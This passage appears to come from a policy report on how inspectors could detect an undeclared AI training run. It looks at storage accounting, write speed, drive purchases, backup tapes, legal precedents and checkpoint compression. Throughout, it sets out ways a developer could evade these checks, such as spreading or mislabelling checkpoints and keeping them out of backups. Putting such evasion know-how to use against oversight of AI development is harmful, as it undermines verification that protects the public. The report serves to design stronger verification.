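Suppose the example developer makes ten declared runs during the 60 days of the hidden one, and every run keeps one full checkpoint a day. With made-up but plausible figures for everything else, the balance might look like this:

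| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Declared checkpoints kept | +8.4 PB |
| Other new data | +40 PB |
| Deletions of older data | −40 PB |
| Unexplained remainder | +0.84 PB |
| Change in stored data | +9.24 PB |

The remainder equals the hidden run's 840 TB only because the other figures are exact. If the developer overstated its other new data by 2%, the remainder would fall almost to zero, and an honest developer that understated the same figure by 2% would appear to be hiding a run.

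Real errors could be much larger. If the figures for new data and deletions were each uncertain by 20%, the combined uncertainty would be about 11 PB, or roughly 5% of the developer's capacity. An error of exactly 5%, or 12 PB, would be large enough to hide about 14 runs like the example.

Inspectors would also have to decide how large a remainder should raise an alarm. Suppose the 12 PB is a standard deviation, and they set the alarm so that an honest developer triggers it 5% of the time. A developer with the hidden run would trigger it 5.8% of the time. To catch the run 90% of the time with the same false-alarm rate, they would need to reduce the standard deviation to about 290 TB, or 0.12% of capacity.

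The balance works better against a careless developer. If the developer saved a checkpoint every 48 minutes and kept them all, the hidden run would add 25 PB and trigger the alarm about two thirds of the time. But if the developer deleted everything except the final weights before the second reading, the run would add only 2 TB. More frequent readings would record some files before they were deleted, but the run's 14 TB a day would still be small compared with the developer's other daily changes.

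On a small cluster used mainly for one project, storage growth can make a training run obvious. Stored data more than doubled during Solar Open's training, and an inspector who expected the cluster to be idle would almost certainly have noticed.

Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem with plutonium. A large reprocessing plant can separate about 8 tonnes a year, so a 1% measurement error comes to 80 kg. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kg as roughly enough for one bomb. It therefore also uses cameras and seals, which can reveal that someone has moved material even when the amount is within the measurement error.

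### What else fills the disks

OpenAI's internal data platform gives some idea of how much other data an AI company holds. In January 2026 it contained more than 600 PB in 70,000 datasets, according to OpenAI's *Inside our in-house data agent*. The platform is for analysing company data rather than storing files beside a training cluster, so it is weak evidence about checkpoints. But its average dataset is about 8.6 TB, so a 14 TB file would not look unusual there for its size alone.

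The total can also change quickly for innocent reasons. ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Built Its Data Agent*, based on an interview with the head of the data platform, reports that OpenAI moved 600 PB between cloud providers in two months. At that average speed, moving 840 TB would take about two hours. During such a move, some data exists in both places until the company deletes the old copy, so if inspectors misjudged when the deletions happened, the balance could be wrong by hundreds of petabytes.

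Storage companies expect AI to create much more data of this kind. In Seagate's *Q4 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive Dave Mosley pointed to records that AI agents keep for later use, and to models for robots and self-driving cars that learn from millions of hours of video. He was speaking to investors and had an interest in predicting demand. TechRadar's *We’re pretty much sold out for calendar 2026* also lists scraped web pages, backups and logs of models in use.

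Mosley also described a newer use, the storage of a model's working memory. When a language model reads a conversation, it calculates two sets of numbers for each token, called keys and values, and uses them again for every later token. If the company keeps these numbers in a "KV cache", the model does not have to reread the whole conversation when the user returns. The cache is far larger than the text. For the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, which has 126 layers with 8 key-value heads of 128 numbers each, stored in 16-bit form, it takes:

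2 × 126 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 516,096 bytes per token

The cache for a conversation of 100,000 tokens would need about 52 GB, although the text would fit in less than half a megabyte. About 16,000 such caches would take up as much space as the hidden run's daily checkpoints. Many newer models use less memory per token, and a company may keep a cache only briefly, but any caches that exist when storage is measured count towards the total.

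| Type of data | What would fit in 840 TB | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | 38 copies of the example run's text | 5.5 trillion tokens, 4 bytes each |
| Video | 373,000 hours | 5 megabits per second |
| Users' conversations | 26 weeks | 800 million weekly users, 40 kilobytes each per week |
| Reinforcement-learning transcripts | 84 million attempts | 10 megabytes each, with screenshots and files |
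| Cached working memory | 16,000 conversations | 100,000 tokens each, Llama 3 405B |

The 800 million is roughly the number of weekly ChatGPT users that OpenAI's post gives for October 2025. The amounts per user and per attempt are guesses, since developers rarely publish them. Plain text takes up little space, so a developer that claimed its chat logs had grown by 10 PB in two months would need to explain how. Storage growth from a hidden run would be much easier to pass off as video, agent records or caches, because a single decision about what to keep can change their volume by petabytes.

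### Narrower accounts

Inspectors could reduce the error by tracking each project's storage separately. Many clusters already give each project a quota, a limit on how much it may store. Suppose the example developer divides its 240 PB equally among 200 projects, so that each has 1.2 PB, and inspectors can predict each project's growth to within 5% of its quota, or 60 TB. If one project held all the hidden run's daily checkpoints, its growth would exceed the prediction by 840 TB, 14 times the error. The project would probably also need a larger quota, and requesting the extra space would leave a record that names a person.

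The developer could avoid this by spreading the checkpoints across projects. Splitting them among 14 projects would add 60 TB to each, which is within the ordinary error. Splitting them among all 200 would add 4.2 TB to each, again 0.35%. The developer would then need either an administrator with access to every project or the help of many project leaders, so more people could report it.

Separate accounts would also improve the estimate of the total. If the errors in the 200 accounts were independent, they would partly cancel out and leave a combined error of about 850 TB instead of 12 PB. That is still three times too large to detect the run reliably. The errors might not be independent, because a change in company policy, such as keeping user logs longer, could affect many projects at once.

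A bigger weakness is that the developer supplies most of the figures. It could label the hidden checkpoints "robot video" and declare an extra 840 TB of video, and the account would still balance. Inspectors would need to test whether the new data matched the developer's description. They could pick random positions within the data added since the last reading and ask to see the file at each one.

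Hidden checkpoints would make up about 2% of the new data in the example, after including the mislabelled files. About 110 random checks would therefore give inspectors a 90% chance of finding one. Sampling from the whole 240 PB would take about 660 checks for the same chance. The balance could not detect the run by itself, but it would be useful because inspectors could use it to identify the new data. They would also need to be able to open the sampled files and recognise a checkpoint. If the developer had kept only the 2 TB of final weights, inspectors would need about 46,000 checks.

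### Write speed beside the accelerators

How fast a site can save data may be a better sign of training than how much it can store. To recover from failures, the example run needs only its last three checkpoints, or 42 TB. That would fit on one of Seagate's newest hard drives, which hold up to 44 TB. But saving a single checkpoint would take 13 hours at 300 megabytes per second, a typical speed for a large hard drive. Developers therefore spread each save across many fast drives.

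Meta's storage system for training Llama 3 is a useful but dated reference. Meta reported in 2024 that it had 240 PB of storage across 7,500 servers with solid-state drives, or about 32 TB per server. It could sustain 2 TB per second and reach 7 TB per second at its peak. Meta said bursts of checkpoint writing were a major challenge because they briefly used all of the system's bandwidth.

At 2 TB per second, the example run could save a 14 TB checkpoint in seven seconds. Saving one every 9.3 minutes would average only 25 GB per second, about 1/80 of what the system could sustain. A developer has little reason to pay for that much spare speed unless it has to handle large bursts of data.

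A site that only runs finished models has less need to write to storage quickly, because it loads the weights and then writes mostly text. If 16,000 accelerators each produced 1,000 tokens per second, they would write about 64 megabytes of text per second, which one hard drive could handle. Inspectors could estimate a site's write speed by counting its drives and network connections, without reading any data. If a developer had declared that a site only served users, inspectors could ask why it needed enough write speed to save 14 TB in seconds.

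Asynchronous checkpointing is weakening this indicator because saves no longer have to be fast. If the example run saves to shared storage every three hours and spreads each save over the whole interval, it needs only 1.3 GB per second, which five hard drives could provide. The accelerator servers' own drives could hold the more frequent copies, and a site that serves users may have the same drives for other reasons.

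Cached working memory could also require very fast storage. If 16,000 accelerators each processed 100 tokens per second with a model like Llama 3 405B, and the site saved all the keys and values, it would write about 830 GB per second. That is fast enough to save the example run's checkpoint in 17 seconds. Counting equipment could not distinguish caching from saving checkpoints. Measuring when the data is written might, because users come and go at different times, whereas a training run normally makes its servers save together at regular intervals.

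Few newer figures have been published for storage beside training clusters, and OpenAI's 600 PB does not fill that gap. Before relying on this test, inspectors would need write speeds from a range of current sites, including sites that cache a lot of working memory. If write speeds at those caching sites overlapped heavily with speeds at training sites, a high speed would justify little more than checking timing data.

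### Buying drives during a shortage

Inspectors could ask drive makers what the developer has bought instead of measuring what is on its disks. That would give them a record from outside the company, but the market in 2026 shows why the record would be hard to interpret.

Large hard drives for data centres, which the industry calls nearline drives, were scarce throughout the year. In January Western Digital's chief executive, Irving Tan, said the company had almost sold out for 2026. Its seven largest customers had placed firm orders, and it had long-term agreements with two of them for 2027 and one for 2028. TechRadar reports that these agreements cover the amount of storage and the price. According to a transcript on Equibles, Seagate had also allocated all its nearline capacity for the year.

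Seagate's commitments later stretched further ahead. In July Mosley said that long-term agreements covered the "vast majority" of its nearline output "into calendar 2028". Shilov (2026), in *Seagate to start qualifying record-setting 50TB HDDs in 2027*, made the stronger claim that most of Seagate's drives were sold out through 2028. By late October, though, Seagate had allocated most of its 2028 capacity and had some agreements running to 2030, according to the Russian news report *Seagate расписала производство жёстких дисков на 2028 год* (2026).

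These agreements are not always firm orders. Asianet Newsable's *WDC Slides Overnight Post-Earnings Despite Goldman’s Upside Call* reports that Western Digital has forecasts of its biggest customers' needs up to 2031, but that long-term agreements cover less of that demand in later years. Seagate's finance chief, Gianluca Romano, said the company generally seeks purchase orders for about four quarters and does not want to set prices three years in advance, according to MarketBeat's *Seagate Technology Sees Widening Storage Gap, Plans Bigger Buybacks*.

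When a company buys storage years ahead, the purchase date is weak evidence of when a training run takes place. A company might agree in 2026 to buy drives that arrive in 2028, before anyone has decided what to store on them, so inspectors who saw the agreement could not connect it to a run. Delivery and installation dates would be more informative, but drives can also sit half empty for months.

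Shortages also give honest companies a reason to buy more than they need. Romano said customers had consistently taken any small amounts of extra capacity Seagate produced, even at substantially higher prices. Mosley said in October that customers had already reserved whatever the company could make beyond its plan (鲍, 2026, *希捷电话会*). So a large order with no clear purpose would be weak evidence of a hidden run.

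The example run would not require a noticeable purchase. Its 840 TB would fit on 20 drives of 44 TB, or about 25 with protection against drive failures. Seagate shipped 195 exabytes to data centres in the quarter that ended in June, an average of 840 TB every 34 seconds. A developer with 240 PB of storage could probably store the run without buying anything.

If the developer rents storage from a cloud company, there may be no purchase to find. The cloud company buys drives for all its customers together, and Seagate says such companies account for the vast majority of its data-centre sales. The cloud company's billing records would be more useful than its orders, because a bill normally shows how much each customer stored each month. At $20 per TB per month, which is close to common list prices, the hidden run would add about $17,000 to a monthly bill of $4.8 million.

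That is the same 0.35% as before, so the bill would be no easier to interpret than the total on the developer's own disks, but the developer could not alter the cloud company's copy of it. The bill would be most useful if the developer had opened a new account only for the hidden run, because that account would grow from nothing by a regular 14 TB a day. A careful developer would instead use an existing account or rent under another company's name.

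### Orders that could point to a secret site

A new site needs its own equipment, so orders are more likely to reveal a secret site than a secret run at a declared one. Meta's Llama 3 cluster had about 24,000 GPUs, with 10 TB of storage for each. At the same ratio, a site with the example run's 16,000 accelerators would have 160 PB of storage, which would take about 3,600 hard drives of 44 TB each. A delivery of that size to an undeclared address would be worth investigating, particularly if the address also received fast network equipment and large power supplies.

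Drive makers could help. IT Brew's *What an IT pro can do during the storage supply apocalypse* describes Western Digital and Seagate as the two companies with the largest shares of the hard-drive market. Seagate secures orders from its data-centre customers before making the drives, under contracts that set the configuration and price, so it should know well in advance what each customer wants. An agreement could require manufacturers to report large deliveries and their destinations.

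A shortage might make an unfamiliar buyer easier to notice. Ashish Nadkarni, an analyst at the research firm IDC, told IT Brew that suppliers serve the biggest cloud companies first and everyone else has to wait. A new company that wanted 160 PB quickly might have to offer an unusually high price or buy drives from many resellers. Using resellers would make the final destination harder to trace, but each reseller would also know about its own sale and could report it.

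Inspectors would need records of individual deliveries, because 160 PB is less than 0.1% of what Seagate ships to data centres in a quarter. Most unfamiliar buyers would be innocent, since film studios, hospitals and research institutes also need large amounts of storage. Inspectors could use a list of big orders to choose sites to check against satellite images and power records, but few of those sites would contain accelerators.

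A violator could also avoid placing a large order. The example run needs 42 TB for its last three checkpoints and about 22 TB for its training text, which would probably fit on the drives that come with its 2,000 accelerator servers. The developer could also reuse old drives from its declared sites. If it replaced its storage every five years, it would retire about 48 PB a year. Reuse would not look odd during a shortage, and Ugur Tigli of the storage company MinIO recommended it to IT Brew's readers.

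Chips would usually be easier to trace than drives. In the June quarter, Seagate sold data-centre customers 195 exabytes of storage for $2.9 billion, or about $15 per TB. At that price, 160 PB would cost $2.4 million, 0.5% of the price of the 16,000 accelerators. Romano likewise said hard drives make up a low- to mid-single-digit percentage of customers' capital spending. Storage orders would be most useful as evidence if a developer bought its drives openly after obtaining its chips through smugglers or before governments began tracking them.

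## What backups and tape archives can preserve

A developer that deletes a hidden model from its disks may still have a copy on a backup tape. Investigators have recovered deleted records this way since at least the 1980s, usually because whoever deleted the originals did not know about the copies or did not control them. A developer that plans to hide a training run can prevent this by leaving the run out of its backups. Inspectors' chances of finding a copy therefore depend on how backup systems ordinarily treat checkpoints and on how well the developer prepared.

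### How backups work

A full backup copies everything in the chosen folders. An incremental backup copies only what has changed since the previous one, so it takes much less time. Many organisations make a full backup every week or month and incremental ones on the nights between.

A snapshot preserves the state of a file system at one moment without copying the data. When someone later deletes a file, the system keeps its contents until the snapshot expires. A deleted 14 TB checkpoint would still take up 14 TB, and an administrator could restore it within minutes. But snapshots are usually stored on the same disks as the original files and often expire within days or weeks.

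Storage systems keep extra copies of files in case a drive fails, but these don't help inspectors, because deleting a file deletes all its copies.

Backups take up space, so operators overwrite old ones on a schedule known as rotation. Suppose a developer keeps nightly backups for 30 days and month-end backups for a year, and has carelessly included the example run's folder. The run lasts from 2 March to 30 April, keeps only its last three checkpoints, and clears the folder on 1 May. This is what the backups would still hold:

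| Date of inspection | Backups that cover the run | Full checkpoints in them | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 May | 31 | 93 | 1,302 TB |
| 16 May | 16 | 48 | 672 TB |
| 1 June | 2 | 6 | 84 TB |
| 1 May a year later | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Even if checkpoints were deleted every few minutes, each nightly backup would copy the three that existed at that moment. The backup software would have to copy them from a snapshot, since each checkpoint lasts only about 28 minutes. The two month-end backups would be enough to show a long run, because the step counters in their checkpoints would differ by about 173,000.

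Backup software also keeps a catalogue, a database that lists the files in each backup, their sizes and dates, and the tape or disk that holds them. Inspectors might spot the example run from the catalogue without loading any tapes, because it would show 42 TB of new files in the same folder every night for two months. Catalogue entries often expire along with the copies they describe. But the software normally backs up the catalogue too, so an older version may list files that the current one omits. A developer that edited the catalogue to hide the run would have to find and edit the old versions as well.

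### Tape cartridges and the records they carry

Many organisations keep their backups and archives on tape, most often in the LTO format. The current generation, LTO-10, comes in 30 TB and 40 TB cartridges, according to LTO Program's *LTO-10 Technology*. Tom's Hardware reports that Fujifilm planned to ship the 40 TB cartridge from January 2026, and that it works in drives already bought for the 30 TB one. The 40 TB cartridge is advertised as holding 100 TB, but this assumes that the data compresses to two fifths of its size, and model weights compress much less than that.

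A 40 TB cartridge would hold two full checkpoints from the example run, or 20 copies of its final weights. At the drive's top speed of 400 megabytes per second, one full checkpoint would take 9.7 hours to write, and the weights alone would take about 83 minutes.

Each cartridge usually has a barcode on its edge, which the robot in a tape library reads to find it. The cartridge also contains a small memory chip that the drive reads and updates by radio. The chip, which holds 32,736 bytes in LTO-10, typically records the cartridge's serial number, how many times drives have loaded it, how much data they have written to it over its life, and the serial numbers of the last few drives that used it. If one of those drives is not on the developer's equipment list, someone may have used the cartridge at another site.

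LTO also comes in a write-once version, which drives will not erase or overwrite. A developer could still shred a write-once cartridge or destroy its encryption key, but could not quietly replace one file with another. The developer chooses which data goes on these cartridges, so they probably would not contain data from a hidden run.

Organisations often send cartridges to a secure vault so that a fire at the data centre cannot destroy both copies. An outside company may run the vault and log each cartridge by barcode as it arrives and leaves. That log is valuable to inspectors because the developer cannot edit it.

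### Comparing the catalogue, the cartridges and the declared runs

Inspectors would copy the catalogue before anyone could change it, then have the tape library's robot scan every barcode. They would compare the catalogue, the scan results and the vault company's log. They would then match the large models in the catalogue to declared runs, as they would for models on disk.

Inspectors could not read everything, because one copy of the example developer's 240 PB would fill 6,000 cartridges of 40 TB, and 100 drives would need about 69 days to read them. Many tapes carry their own list of files, which takes far less time to read. At three minutes per cartridge, ten drives could collect the lists from all 6,000 in 30 hours. Inspectors would need older drives for an older archive, because LTO-10 drives cannot read tapes from earlier generations.

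| Discrepancy | Possible innocent cause | What inspectors could check |
|---|---|---|
| The catalogue lists a model with no matching run | A downloaded model, or one older than the agreement | The model itself, restored from tape |
| A cartridge is in the catalogue but not on the shelf | Loss, damage or scheduled disposal | The vault log and disposal records |
| A cartridge is on the shelf but not in the catalogue | Expired entries, or a change of backup software | The chip, then the list of files |
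| The chip shows more writing than the catalogue explains | Reuse in rotation | Older versions of the catalogue |
| The chip names an unknown drive | A drive that the developer has since replaced | Purchase and repair records |

A missing cartridge is hard to interpret. If the developer lost one in 1,000 each year, six would disappear, and any of them could have held the hidden model. But the catalogue would normally still show what was on a lost cartridge. Inspectors should therefore worry most when its catalogue entry is also missing, or when the vault log shows someone collected the tape just before the inspection.

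Inspectors can identify the contents of an unexplained cartridge more easily, because they can load it. If the contents are encrypted and the developer says it has no key, inspectors face the same problem as with encrypted data on disk.

The chip's running total of data written to the tape is mainly useful for archive tapes, which the developer should fill only once. If the catalogue lists 26 TB on a tape and the chip shows 40 TB written, the developer needs to explain the other 14 TB. A backup tape that the developer refills every month could reach a total of 480 TB in a year, and nobody would notice another 14 TB.

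### Whether developers back up checkpoints

There is little public evidence about what AI developers' backups preserve, and none of the leading developers seems to have published its rules for backing up checkpoints. Evidence about storage in general suggests that they back up very few of the checkpoints a run saves.

One reason is cost. Backing up the example run's 2.17 PB of checkpoints a day would keep 63 tape drives running continuously and fill about 3,250 cartridges in 60 days, mostly with files no longer needed. Supercomputing centres face the same problem with other large calculations. They commonly tell users that scratch space, the fast temporary storage, has no backup and that the system will delete old files from it. Training clusters probably work similarly.

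Developers have better reasons to keep finished models. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it has publicly released, and of later models with significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. The promise covers models that a developer would probably declare anyway, not intermediate checkpoints.

*Class Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to OpenAI's Objection* (2025), filed by authors who are suing OpenAI, contends that two sets of books are the only training datasets the company says it has ever deleted. If that is right, OpenAI keeps its datasets by default. It may not do the same with checkpoints, because those from a single training run can take up far more storage than the text used in it.

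Some developers may also have tape copies without owning any tapes. The LTO Program lists cloud companies' cheapest storage tier among the uses of its cartridges, so an archived checkpoint could be stored on a cloud company's tape alongside other customers' data. Inspectors would then need the cloud company's catalogue, and probably its permission.

### The White House e-mails

The best-known recovery of this kind comes from the Iran-Contra affair, in which US officials secretly sold arms to Iran and passed the profits to rebels in Nicaragua. Two of the officials, Oliver North and John Poindexter, wrote to each other on PROFS, an IBM e-mail system used by the National Security Council. Poindexter had arranged for North to write to him directly, so their messages bypassed the office that normally filtered staff e-mail. But they still used the same computers as everyone else, which operators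 backed up to tape nightly and weekly.

The scheme became public in November 1986. *Preserving the U.S. Government's White House Electronic Mail* (Wallace, 1998) describes how North then deleted 736 messages and Poindexter 5,012, one at a time. But the White House Communications Agency, which ran the system, had set some backup tapes aside. Together with the live system, the tapes gave investigators three snapshots of each man's files, taken just before and just after the exposure. Any message that was in an earlier snapshot but not in a later one had been deleted. Inspectors could compare old and new backup catalogues in the same way to find models that had disappeared.

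Both men were refusing to answer questions at the time. The Los Angeles Times' *Computer Helps Panel Reconstruct Personal Messages* (1987) reports that the computer records allowed investigators to trace the pair's activities, which they had been unable to do until then. The messages became crucial evidence at the men's criminal trials. Juries convicted both, but an appeals court later threw out the verdicts because of testimony they had given Congress under immunity.

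North told Congress that he had believed deleted messages were gone for good. He was probably typical. *Known Users*, an account written during the first inquiry, reports that most people on the system did not know it kept copies. Robert McFarlane, Poindexter's predecessor, did know and told the investigators. According to the same account, PROFS kept a copy of everything, but Wallace's description of the rotation makes that unlikely. If the agency had not pulled the tapes, later backups would presumably have overwritten them.

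In January 1989, the outgoing administration planned to erase the rest of the tapes. The National Security Archive, a private research library, heard of the plan by chance from a government archivist and obtained a court order that stopped it with less than 48 hours to go. The government argued that staff had already printed out anything important. Courts rejected that argument in 1993, partly because the printouts often left out who had received a message and when. A developer that offered inspectors a list of its models instead of the backups would raise a similar problem, because the list could omit who created each file and when.

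Later White House cases show that backups are an unreliable historical record. In 2000 the president's lawyer told Congress that thousands of missing e-mails were safe on tape, but that a contractor would need 170 days to restore them, according to the Los Angeles Times article *E-Mail Records Intact, White House Aide Says*. The next administration regularly recycled its tapes until October 2003. By early 2008, it had preliminarily identified 202 days with no preserved e-mail from the president's office, according to the National Security Archive (2008). An official testified that each backup captured the system only at the moment it was made. An e-mail or a model checkpoint that was created and deleted between two backups would therefore never reach a tape.

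### Zubulake v. UBS Warburg

Laura Zubulake accused her employer, the bank UBS, of sex discrimination and asked for e-mails that she believed survived only on backup tapes and other archives. UBS said restoring them would cost about $175,000, plus lawyers' time, according to eDiscovery Law's *Zubulake I*. In May 2003, Judge Scheindlin ordered the bank to provide e-mails from its servers, its optical disks and a selection of the tapes (*Zubulake v. UBS Warburg LLC*, 2003).

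UBS had told its employees in August 2001 to keep all relevant documents. Its lawyers did not tell the technicians to stop reusing backup tapes until August 2002, after Zubulake had asked for e-mails stored on them. When the two sides restored the tapes, they found that some were missing. They also found relevant e-mails that someone had deleted from the bank's system after Zubulake's first formal complaint and that existed only on tape, as eDiscovery Law's *Zubulake IV* describes.

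In October 2003 Scheindlin ruled that UBS had been obliged to preserve the tapes. She would not yet let the jury infer that the missing tapes would have hurt the bank's case, but she made UBS pay for questioning some witnesses again. In July 2004, after more deletions had come to light, she allowed the jury to infer this. The jury awarded Zubulake about $29 million in April 2005.

UBS as an organisation knew about its tapes, even if the employees who deleted the e-mails were not thinking of them. Different people were responsible for the instruction to keep documents and the routine for reusing tapes. This separation allowed the copies to survive on tapes that had not yet been reused, but it also led to the loss of other tapes.

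According to CCBJ, a journal for company lawyers, the ruling lets a company keep recycling tapes that it holds only for disaster recovery, even when it expects a lawsuit. However, the company must keep any tape that it can identify as holding the files of "key players". An AI agreement could adopt a similar rule. Developers would recycle most backups as usual, but once inspectors raised a question, they would have to set aside the tapes that covered particular researchers or training clusters.

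### OpenAI's deleted datasets and chat logs

In 2018 an OpenAI employee downloaded pirated books from the website Library Genesis. OpenAI turned them into two datasets, Books1 and Books2, and used them to train GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. It deleted both datasets in mid-2022. When authors sued and asked for the data, OpenAI told them in March 2024 that the datasets were gone, and the next month it told the court that it was looking for copies.

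Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025) reports that by February 2025 the authors suing OpenAI were saying it had produced the two datasets. In a letter to the court that August, OpenAI (2025) said it had recovered the versions used for GPT-3, and that the data for GPT-3.5 was a subset of them. The plaintiffs contend that the recovered versions are incomplete. One employee's original download is still missing. OpenAI thinks he either did not keep it or did not move it when the company changed to new storage.

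The letter cites testimony about the recovery but does not say where the copies were, which may have been a backup, a researcher's folder or another system. OpenAI had also been looking for documents from which it could rebuild the datasets, so "recovered" might not mean it found the original files. In March 2024, its lawyers apparently did not know of any copies. The case is good evidence that copies of large files can outlast a deliberate deletion at a leading AI company, but much weaker evidence about backup tapes.

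A similar search would be harder for inspectors. OpenAI searched its own systems, a court had jurisdiction over the company, and the authors knew the datasets' names. A developer hiding a training run would not want to find a forgotten copy, and inspectors would not know what to ask for.

The reason for the deletion is still in dispute. OpenAI first told the authors that it deleted the datasets because it no longer used them, and later said that its reasons were confidential legal advice. The authors say the datasets were still in use. In November 2025, magistrate judge Ona Wang ruled that OpenAI had given up its right to keep the advice secret. Stein (2026), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, overturned that decision in February. According to a December filing by OpenAI (2025), the authors have learned when the deletion happened, who took part and what technical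 steps they used. If a developer consulted its lawyers before deleting a model, inspectors could likewise learn when and how it was deleted but not why, unless the agreement dealt with legal privilege.

AI companies can also have good legal reasons to delete data. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025), a website that follows these lawsuits, points out that a judge in a separate case faulted Anthropic for storing pirated books permanently instead of deleting them. Its comment on the two rulings was that companies can be faulted whether they delete data or keep it.

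The dispute over ChatGPT's logs involved the same judges, but those copies survived because of a court order. On 13 May 2025, Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig*, ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even where users had asked for deletion or privacy laws might require it. OpenAI knew what it was keeping and why. The duty to keep new logs ended that September, but the company still had to keep those it had already saved.

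In January 2026 Stein upheld an order for OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026). In March Wang ordered it to hand over another 88 million from before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected text. She had not yet decided whether to penalise the company, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

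An order like Wang's can stop future deletions but cannot recover data already deleted. It would also be hard to apply to checkpoints. If inspectors told the example developer to stop all deletions, its ten declared runs could write 21.7 PB a day and fill 40 PB of free space in less than two days. Training would then have to halt unless the order exempted routine recovery checkpoints.

### Whether a developer hiding a run would make the same mistake

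A developer planning an undeclared run has months to prepare and usually runs its own backups. North and Poindexter, by contrast, had only days to destroy evidence, on a system that another agency ran, and UBS's employees did not control the tape schedule. OpenAI was not hiding the datasets' existence, since it had described them in a paper published in 2020.

An organization hiding a training run may not need to do anything unusual to keep its checkpoints out of backups. If scratch space isn't backed up, checkpoints saved there will never reach a tape, and no setting will show that someone left them out on purpose. If the backups do cover the folder, an administrator can exclude it with one line in a settings file. That line is a record inspectors could ask about, but backup systems often contain hundreds of exclusions for ordinary reasons.

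The final weights are harder to leave unprotected. The example run would use 23 million chip-hours, worth $46 million at $2 an hour, so keeping only one copy of the result would be reckless. But a second copy needs only 2 TB, so the developer could store it on a separate drive or off site instead of in the normal backup system.

The recoveries described here also make backups look more reliable than they are, because people seldom hear about deletions that worked. The White House's recycled tapes are a partial exception, because investigators expected e-mail for every day and could count the days with none. Inspectors have no comparable series in which a hidden training run would leave a gap.

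Backups would still expose some violators. Researchers running a secret project may not manage its storage, so they may not know that someone added their folder to the nightly backup or took a snapshot before a software upgrade. North and Poindexter avoided the officials who read staff e-mail but forgot about the e-mail system's backups. Researchers who kept a run out of the job records but saved its checkpoints to ordinary shared storage could make a similar mistake.

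An agreement could make such errors more likely by giving an outside body control over some of the copies, as the Communications Agency had with PROFS. Suppose that body took a snapshot of all the developer's shared storage on one random night each month and locked it for 30 days. A 60-day run would overlap with about two snapshots. If the hidden run and the ten declared ones each had three checkpoints on disk at the time, each snapshot would preserve 462 TB of checkpoints, or 0.2% of the developer's storage. It would also keep everything else the developer deleted that month. At the rate assumed earlier for the storage balance, that would be about 20 PB, or 8% of capacity, which is a lot of space to give up during a drive shortage. The developer could still avoid the snapshots by saving the hidden run's checkpoints only to the drives inside its accelerator servers.

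## Compression, small experiments and copies held elsewhere

Inspectors could search every disk and tape and still miss work that leaves little data on site. A developer can compress its checkpoints, restricted research may need only small models, and the finished weights of a large model fit on a drive that someone can carry out of the building. Compression matters least because full checkpoints from the example run would still take up several terabytes each, though their size would be a poor guide to the model inside. Small experiments and off-site copies are harder to deal with because there may be no large file on the premises.

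### Lossless compression and stored differences

Lossless compression shrinks a file so that software can restore it exactly. One common method, Huffman coding, gives short codes to values that occur often and longer codes to rare ones. It works well on only part of each model weight. A weight in the widely used bfloat16 format has 1 bit for its sign, 8 for its rough size and 7 for its exact value. Most weights in a model are of similar size, so the 8 size bits repeat the same few patterns and compress well, but the other 8 bits are close to random and hardly compress.

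Compressors for models therefore separate the predictable half of each number from the random half. If the first byte shrinks from 8 bits to 3 and the second stays at 8, a weight takes 11 bits instead of 16, a saving of 31%. *Towards Efficient LLM Storage Reduction via Tensor Deduplication and Delta Compression* (Wang, Lan and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for ZipNN, a compressor of this kind, which saved 34.6% on 1,742 models from the public site Hugging Face after duplicate files were removed. At that rate, the example model's weights would shrink from 2 TB to about 1.3 TB.

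Software can save more space by storing a model as its differences from a similar one. The system that Wang and colleagues later published as *ZipLLM* (2026) compares a fine-tuned model bit by bit with the model it came from, writing 0 where the bits match and 1 where they differ. Fine-tuning changes most weights only slightly, so the result is mostly zeros and compresses well. Combined with the removal of duplicate files and matrices, this cut the collection from 20.2 TB to about 10.2 TB, a saving of 49.5%.

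A model trained from scratch would benefit less from this compression. All 1,742 models belonged to five series, so nearly every one had a closely related model to compare with. When there is no related model, the system uses ZipNN instead. The system also records which original it used for each model, which could help inspectors because a large new model with no original would stand out in those records.

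The same comparison gives a rough lineage test. Wang and colleagues calculate the average number of bits that differ per weight and treat two models as related if it is below 4. This was right 93.5% of the time. At that rate, inspectors who made 10,000 such comparisons would get about 650 wrong answers, so they could use the method to sort files, but it isn't accurate enough to settle a dispute.

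Successive checkpoints from one run also resemble each other. In *Lossless Compression for LLM Tensor Incremental Snapshots*, Waddington and Constantinescu (2024) analysed more than 28 TiB of checkpoints from six public models and built a compressor, LMC, that reduced the data to about 60% of its original size. LMC would be fast enough for the example run. It handled 2.78 GiB per second on 16 processor cores, so each of the run's 2,000 servers could compress its 7 GB share in under three seconds.

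The differences become smaller as training converges. In a sample from BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, the differences between checkpoints' weights compressed to about 40% of their original size early in training and to less than 10% near the end. A folder where newer difference files are gradually smaller might therefore be a sign of a training run, though nobody seems to have tested this. BLOOM's checkpoints were 329 GiB each, or 2 bytes per parameter, so they held only weights. The result is therefore little evidence of how well the optimizer state, which makes up most of a full checkpoint, would compress.

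### Why optimizer state limits the saving

BitSnap, a program described by Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *BITSNAP*, compresses both parts. For the weights, it saves one complete checkpoint as a base. Each later checkpoint then needs one bit per parameter to mark whether the weight has changed, plus 2 bytes for each new value:

bytes needed = (parameters ÷ 8) + 2 × (parameters that changed)

For a trillion-parameter model, the marks take 125 GB. If no weights changed, the file would contain only the marks and be 16 times smaller than the original 2 TB. If 15% changed, the file would be 425 GB, about 5 times smaller.

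For the optimizer state, which here includes the 32-bit copy of the weights, BitSnap sorts the numbers into groups of similar values and replaces each with a short code. This roughly halves their size but loses some precision. With the best reported ratios, a full checkpoint from the example run would take:

2 TB ÷ 16 + 12 TB ÷ 2 = 6.1 TB

The 16-fold reduction therefore makes the whole checkpoint only 2.3 times smaller. Even if the weights took no space, 6 TB of optimizer state would remain.

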